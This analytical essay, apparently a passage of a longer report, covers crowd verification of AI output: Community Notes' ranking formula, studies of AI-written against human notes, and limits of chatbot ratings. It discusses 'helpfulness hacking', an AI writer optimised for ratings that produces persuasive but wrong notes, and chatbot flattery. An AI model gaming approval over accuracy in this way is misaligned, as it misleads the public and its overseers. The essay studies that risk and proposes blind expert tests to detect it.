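Evidence on individual reports is just as limited. Crowdworkers upheld only about half of the "inappropriate" flags from BlenderBot 3's users. In the WeAudit study, 84 crowdworkers checked the reports, and on average 80% of them said they understood why the writer found the images harmful. This measures whether a report was understandable, not whether it was correct. A reader can follow an argument about six images without knowing whether a larger sample would show the same pattern.

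Verification by vote can also reject good reports. The researchers found a few reports that everyone on their team understood but most of the crowdworkers did not. They suspect the people who wrote them belonged to marginalised groups with few members among the crowdworkers.

Rerunning the prompt is a better check, but one attempt isn't enough because chatbots and image generators vary their answers. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 10% of the time, ten attempts will produce no harmful answers about 35% of the time. A company could take a random sample of reports, run each prompt many times alongside a suitable comparison prompt, and have people who understand the harm judge the results without knowing which prompt the user reported. This would show what share of the reports are confirmed and how often each reported problem occurs.

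## Community Notes: ratings of AI-written notes

Community Notes is the fact-checking programme on X. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. Many people judge the same note, just as the people who tested Twitter's cropping tool could check one another's claims because they were all looking at the same pictures. According to X's help page, a note appears publicly under a post if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful.

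X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that by June 2026 one system, the Community Writer, was producing 52% of the notes that X displayed. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which released the system. AI systems may write notes, but only people may rate them, so a crowd decides which AI-written notes the public sees. These raters differ from both groups discussed so far in that they are unpaid and judge text written for other people, not answers to their own questions.

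### How ratings decide which notes appear

Raters mark a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a proposal for AI writers that three X employees co-wrote, give the formula at the core of the ranking algorithm. It predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

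- $\mu$ is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- $i_u$ is the rater term, which is higher for people who approve of most notes.
- $i_n$ is the note term, or helpfulness score. It is the approval left over after the other terms have explained what they can.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are viewpoint factors for the rater and the note. Their product is positive when a note suits the rater's viewpoint and negative when it doesn't.

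The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, without any data on how raters vote in elections. People who often disagree about the same notes end up with factors of opposite sign. In practice the factor closely follows politics, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it, as Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

X displays a note if its note term is high enough. The usual threshold in X's ranking guide has long been 0.40. The fitting process pulls every note term towards zero, so a note with few ratings scores low even if they are all positive. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum at ten ratings.

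Other rules can override the score. According to documentation updated in March 2025 (Community Notes, 2025), a note needs a higher score if "incorrect" ratings are "surprisingly popular" among people who would be unlikely to give them. If the signal is strong, X blocks the note. This resembles the method of Prelec and colleagues, except that the expected number of votes is calculated from raters' past behaviour, so raters don't have to predict it.

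### Why the note with more votes can lose

Suppose 100 people rate each of two notes. For simplicity, we assume left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, all raters are equally generous ($i_u = 0$), $\mu$ is 0.20, and nothing pulls the scores towards zero.

| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | Total approvals | Note term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
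| Note A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80 | 0.375 |
| Note B | 35 of 50 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 70 | 0.50 |

For note A, the formula has to predict 0.95 on the left and 0.20 on the right:

$$0.20 + i_n - f_n = 0.95 \qquad\qquad 0.20 + i_n + f_n = 0.20$$

Adding the two equations gives $i_n = 0.375$, and subtracting them gives $f_n = -0.375$. Note A therefore falls just short of the 0.40 needed for display. Viewpoint explains none of Note B's approval, so its note term is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, and X displays it even though it got ten fewer approving votes than Note A.

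In this simplified case, the note term is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus $\mu$, regardless of how many people on each side rated the note. One side therefore can't get a note published just by having more raters. But the formula doesn't measure whether a note is true. Note A could be an accurate correction of something many right-leaning people believe.

### How accurate displayed notes are

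The best-known expert check is a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* by Allen and colleagues, who examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and, according to Miller and colleagues, found 97% of them entirely accurate. That is a very good result, but the study appeared more than a year before X allowed AI writers, and good sources on vaccines are easy to find.

It also doesn't show how well raters catch errors. Suppose volunteers propose 1,000 notes, and X displays 100, of which 97 are accurate. If 970 of the 1,000 were accurate, the raters did no better than choosing at random. If only 900 were, the raters let through 3 of the 100 wrong notes (3%) and 97 of the 900 accurate ones (11%), so they filtered out errors. Experts would have to check the rejected notes too to tell these cases apart.

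### Notes that never appear, or appear late

Most notes never reach the public. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a think-tank study of public data from September 2025 to March 2026, found that X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones. Among notes that got a final verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones succeeded. These figures imply that about 80% of AI notes and 87% of human notes never got a verdict.

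R Street Institute blames a shortage of ratings, and suggests that steering raters towards notes by the writers with the best records could nearly double the number of displayed notes. This estimate assumes that the undecided notes are about as good as the decided ones. That is doubtful, because 46% of the undecided notes in Miller and colleagues' data had at least ten ratings. Those notes more likely stayed undecided because raters disagreed or were lukewarm.

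In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, an election researcher who runs an AI note writer reports that making a correction accurate and neutrally worded is "no guarantee that raters will publish it". Organised voting may be one reason. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that refuted a baseless claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and was rated "helpful" in about three hours. The person who had posted the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and it lost that status within about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but the journalists found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and one other.

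Successful notes often come late. The median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) quotes a *Nature Communications* study of 237,180 posts with notes and their reposts. The study found that notes reduce a post's spread once they appear, but that they often appear after the early stage, when the post spreads fastest.

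AI writers can't start immediately either, because they choose from lists of posts that users have asked about or questioned. In June 2026, the median post was about three hours old when it reached the largest list and ten hours old when it reached the smallest. The fastest tenth of posts reached the largest list within nine minutes of being published.

### AI-written and human-written notes compared

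AI writers work only on posts that users have already flagged, while people can write a note on any post. This difference may explain some of the gap in R Street Institute's headline comparison, 18.0% for AI writers against 8.9% for people.

Li and Bakker avoided much of this problem by comparing notes on the same posts. From November 2025 to January 2026, they ran an AI writer that used one commercial model to research each post and another to write the note. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Together, the AI and human notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

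X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, whereas R Street Institute found a higher rate for AI notes. The 18% is also about double the general rate for human notes. This suggests that it is easier to write successful notes for flagged posts, and that some of the AI writers' apparent advantage comes from the posts they work on.

Li and Bakker argue that the raw figures understate their AI writer's performance. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, so they had longer to collect ratings. The human notes received a median of 51 ratings, against 22 for the AI notes. Individual ratings favoured the AI notes, which scored about 0.10 higher among politically central raters on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among more partisan raters, especially on the right.

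When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were identical in 71.0% of comparisons, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8%, and the human note was rated higher in 13.2%. Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The difference in scores was statistically significant, but the difference in how many notes would have been displayed was not. The AI notes therefore satisfied raters at least as well as the human notes, and any advantage was small.

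Raters can also tick reasons for their verdicts, and these give some idea of what they liked.

| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Among ratings that were at least partly positive* | | |
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| *Among ratings that were at least partly negative* | | |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
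| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Raters preferred the AI's sources and tone, but when they criticised a note, they were about equally likely to call it incorrect whether the AI or a human had written it. (The small difference in the last row is not statistically significant.) AI notes got fewer negative ratings, so this doesn't mean they got as many complaints about accuracy overall. The AI writer's most distinctive fault was correcting jokes, satire and opinions as if they were factual claims.

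Li and Bakker checked the sources independently, using ratings of news outlets. The AI's sources scored somewhat higher for factual reporting, at 3.48 against 3.21 for the human writers' sources on a scale from 0 to 5. However, only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human writers' links led to a rated outlet. A note can also misdescribe a reputable source.

### The risk of persuasive but wrong notes

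Before X admitted any AI writer, Li and colleagues warned that a system optimised for helpfulness scores may become very good at writing notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. They call this "helpfulness hacking". It becomes possible whenever helpfulness ratings diverge from accuracy, and they expect it to get harder to spot as models become better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. The same problem arises when chatbots are trained on approval, but in Community Notes it occurs in public.

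The Community Writer tries to win approval at nearly every stage:

1. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note, and the system drops many of the others.
2. Two versions of SpaceXAI's model Grok draft notes. One has had extra training on what people previously found helpful. The other has instructions to make its notes "convincing, concise, objective, and well sourced".
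3. The system takes up to three drafts from each version and keeps the one that another model predicts raters will like best.
4. A further model, also trained on Community Notes data, rejects notes that seem unlikely to succeed.
5. After submission, the system checks the ratings every 60 seconds and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. It may submit a revised note an hour or three hours later.

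X's rules give other AI writers the same incentive. An AI writer may publish 50 notes a day if its successes exceed its failures by 10% of its recent notes, and 500 a day if that margin reaches 20%.

The system works well by the measure it was built for. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones while using only 22% of raters' ratings. But Miller and colleagues judge notes by whether raters approved them, so their results would look just as good if raters had approved some notes that were persuasive but wrong.

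Li and Bakker's study also can't show what training on note ratings does, because they used commercial models with no special training on those ratings. They did find that raters reward good sources and a neutral tone, which a system could learn to imitate without getting the facts right.

The risk may be smaller here than in a chatbot because notes are public, they cite sources that anyone can open, and people who dislike a note have a motive to look for mistakes. The Community Writer also compares images in a post with screenshots of the cited pages, which checks evidence as well as popularity. X has also tested Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a note and contributors improve it "through ratings and suggestions" (Social Media Today, *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes*). Contributors can use suggestions to explain to the AI what is wrong with a draft, which they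 can't do with a low rating.

To help raters, Li and colleagues propose having one AI attack a note and another defend it. This may work, though the debates tested in *Human-AI Complementarity* didn't make raters more accurate.

Experts could test for helpfulness hacking directly by fact-checking random samples of displayed notes from before and after a round of training, without knowing which version produced each note. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong notes from 3% to 6%, they would need about 750 notes from each version. This is feasible because the Community Writer's notes appeared on roughly 3,600 posts in the 28 days that Miller and colleagues studied, and X publishes the notes and ratings. Outsiders would find the test much harder to run on other platforms. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Meta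 and TikTok release neither the algorithms behind their versions of Community Notes nor the ratings.

### Errors that both sides share

Requiring agreement across political sides removes one kind of mistake. Suppose a rater's verdict on a note differs from what its accuracy deserves by

$$e_{un} = b_n + f_u\, g_n + \varepsilon_{un}$$

Here $b_n$ is a mistake that everyone makes about the note, $f_u\,g_n$ is a mistake that depends on the rater's politics, and $\varepsilon_{un}$ is individual carelessness. With many raters, carelessness averages out. The viewpoint factors capture the political mistake, so it doesn't affect the note term. Only the note term can capture the shared mistake $b_n$, so the note's score rises by the full amount.

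A hypothetical note gives a wrong but plausible maximum dose for a painkiller. On each side of politics, 5% of raters are nurses, and only 10% of the nurses approve of the note, compared with 90% of the other raters. The approval rate is 86% on both sides, and with the same $\mu$ as before, the note term is 0.66. The dangerous note scores well above note B, which passed with 0.50. The nurses' objections don't show up as a difference in viewpoint, because there are nurses on both sides and too few of them to shift either average much.

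The rule about surprisingly popular "incorrect" ratings might catch this note if enough nurses choose that label and the rule is sensitive enough. However, X gives contributors credit when their ratings match a note's eventual verdict and takes it away when they don't. Its main model also excludes raters without a record of recognising notes that appeal to both sides. This keeps out careless and partisan raters, but nurses who correctly reject popular medical errors also lose credit, much as Dawid and Skene's method can mark down a rater who is right when most others are wrong.

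AI writers may make shared errors more common. A human writer's misunderstanding usually affects a few notes, while a mistake that the Community Writer repeats could affect a large share of the notes X displays. Competing notes might expose the mistake, but 42% of posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a human.

### How far this applies to chatbots

The ranking formula needs many people to rate the same note, and each person to rate many notes. Otherwise it can't distinguish whether a high rating reflects a good note or a generous rater, or identify which raters usually disagree with each other. Most chatbot answers get no ratings. Even if a company grouped similar answers, each person would still be judging a different conversation, and their approval might depend on what they had hoped to hear.

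Political disagreement may also be the wrong kind of disagreement to use for detecting flattery. Requiring approval from both sides is a good safeguard for a note about an election, but people on the left and the right both enjoy being told they were right in a quarrel, so both could approve of a flattering answer. A company would instead need raters who differ in whether they benefit from the flattery, such as the two people who quarrelled.

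Community Notes also differs from chatbot ratings in timing. X withholds a note from the general public until raters approve it, so few people see a wrong note that nobody rates. A chatbot asks for a rating after showing its answer, so the user sees a harmful answer whether or not anyone rates it.

A company could copy part of the system by showing a sample of anonymised answers to a panel of people with different viewpoints. The ratings would then come from recruited raters instead of the company's users, and the company would have to protect the privacy of the conversations. It could also adapt a method that Li and colleagues suggest for training note writers, in which a model predicts how several kinds of people would rate a text, then combines the predictions into a note term. This would work on private answers that nobody else had read, but the model would learn any mistakes that those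 people share.

The method fits best where a chatbot answers in public. X users often reply to a post by asking Grok whether the post is true. Contributors can write notes on any post, presumably including Grok's answers, and other people can then rate those notes. Someone other than the person who asked might therefore correct a wrong public answer, but they couldn't correct the same answer in a private chat.
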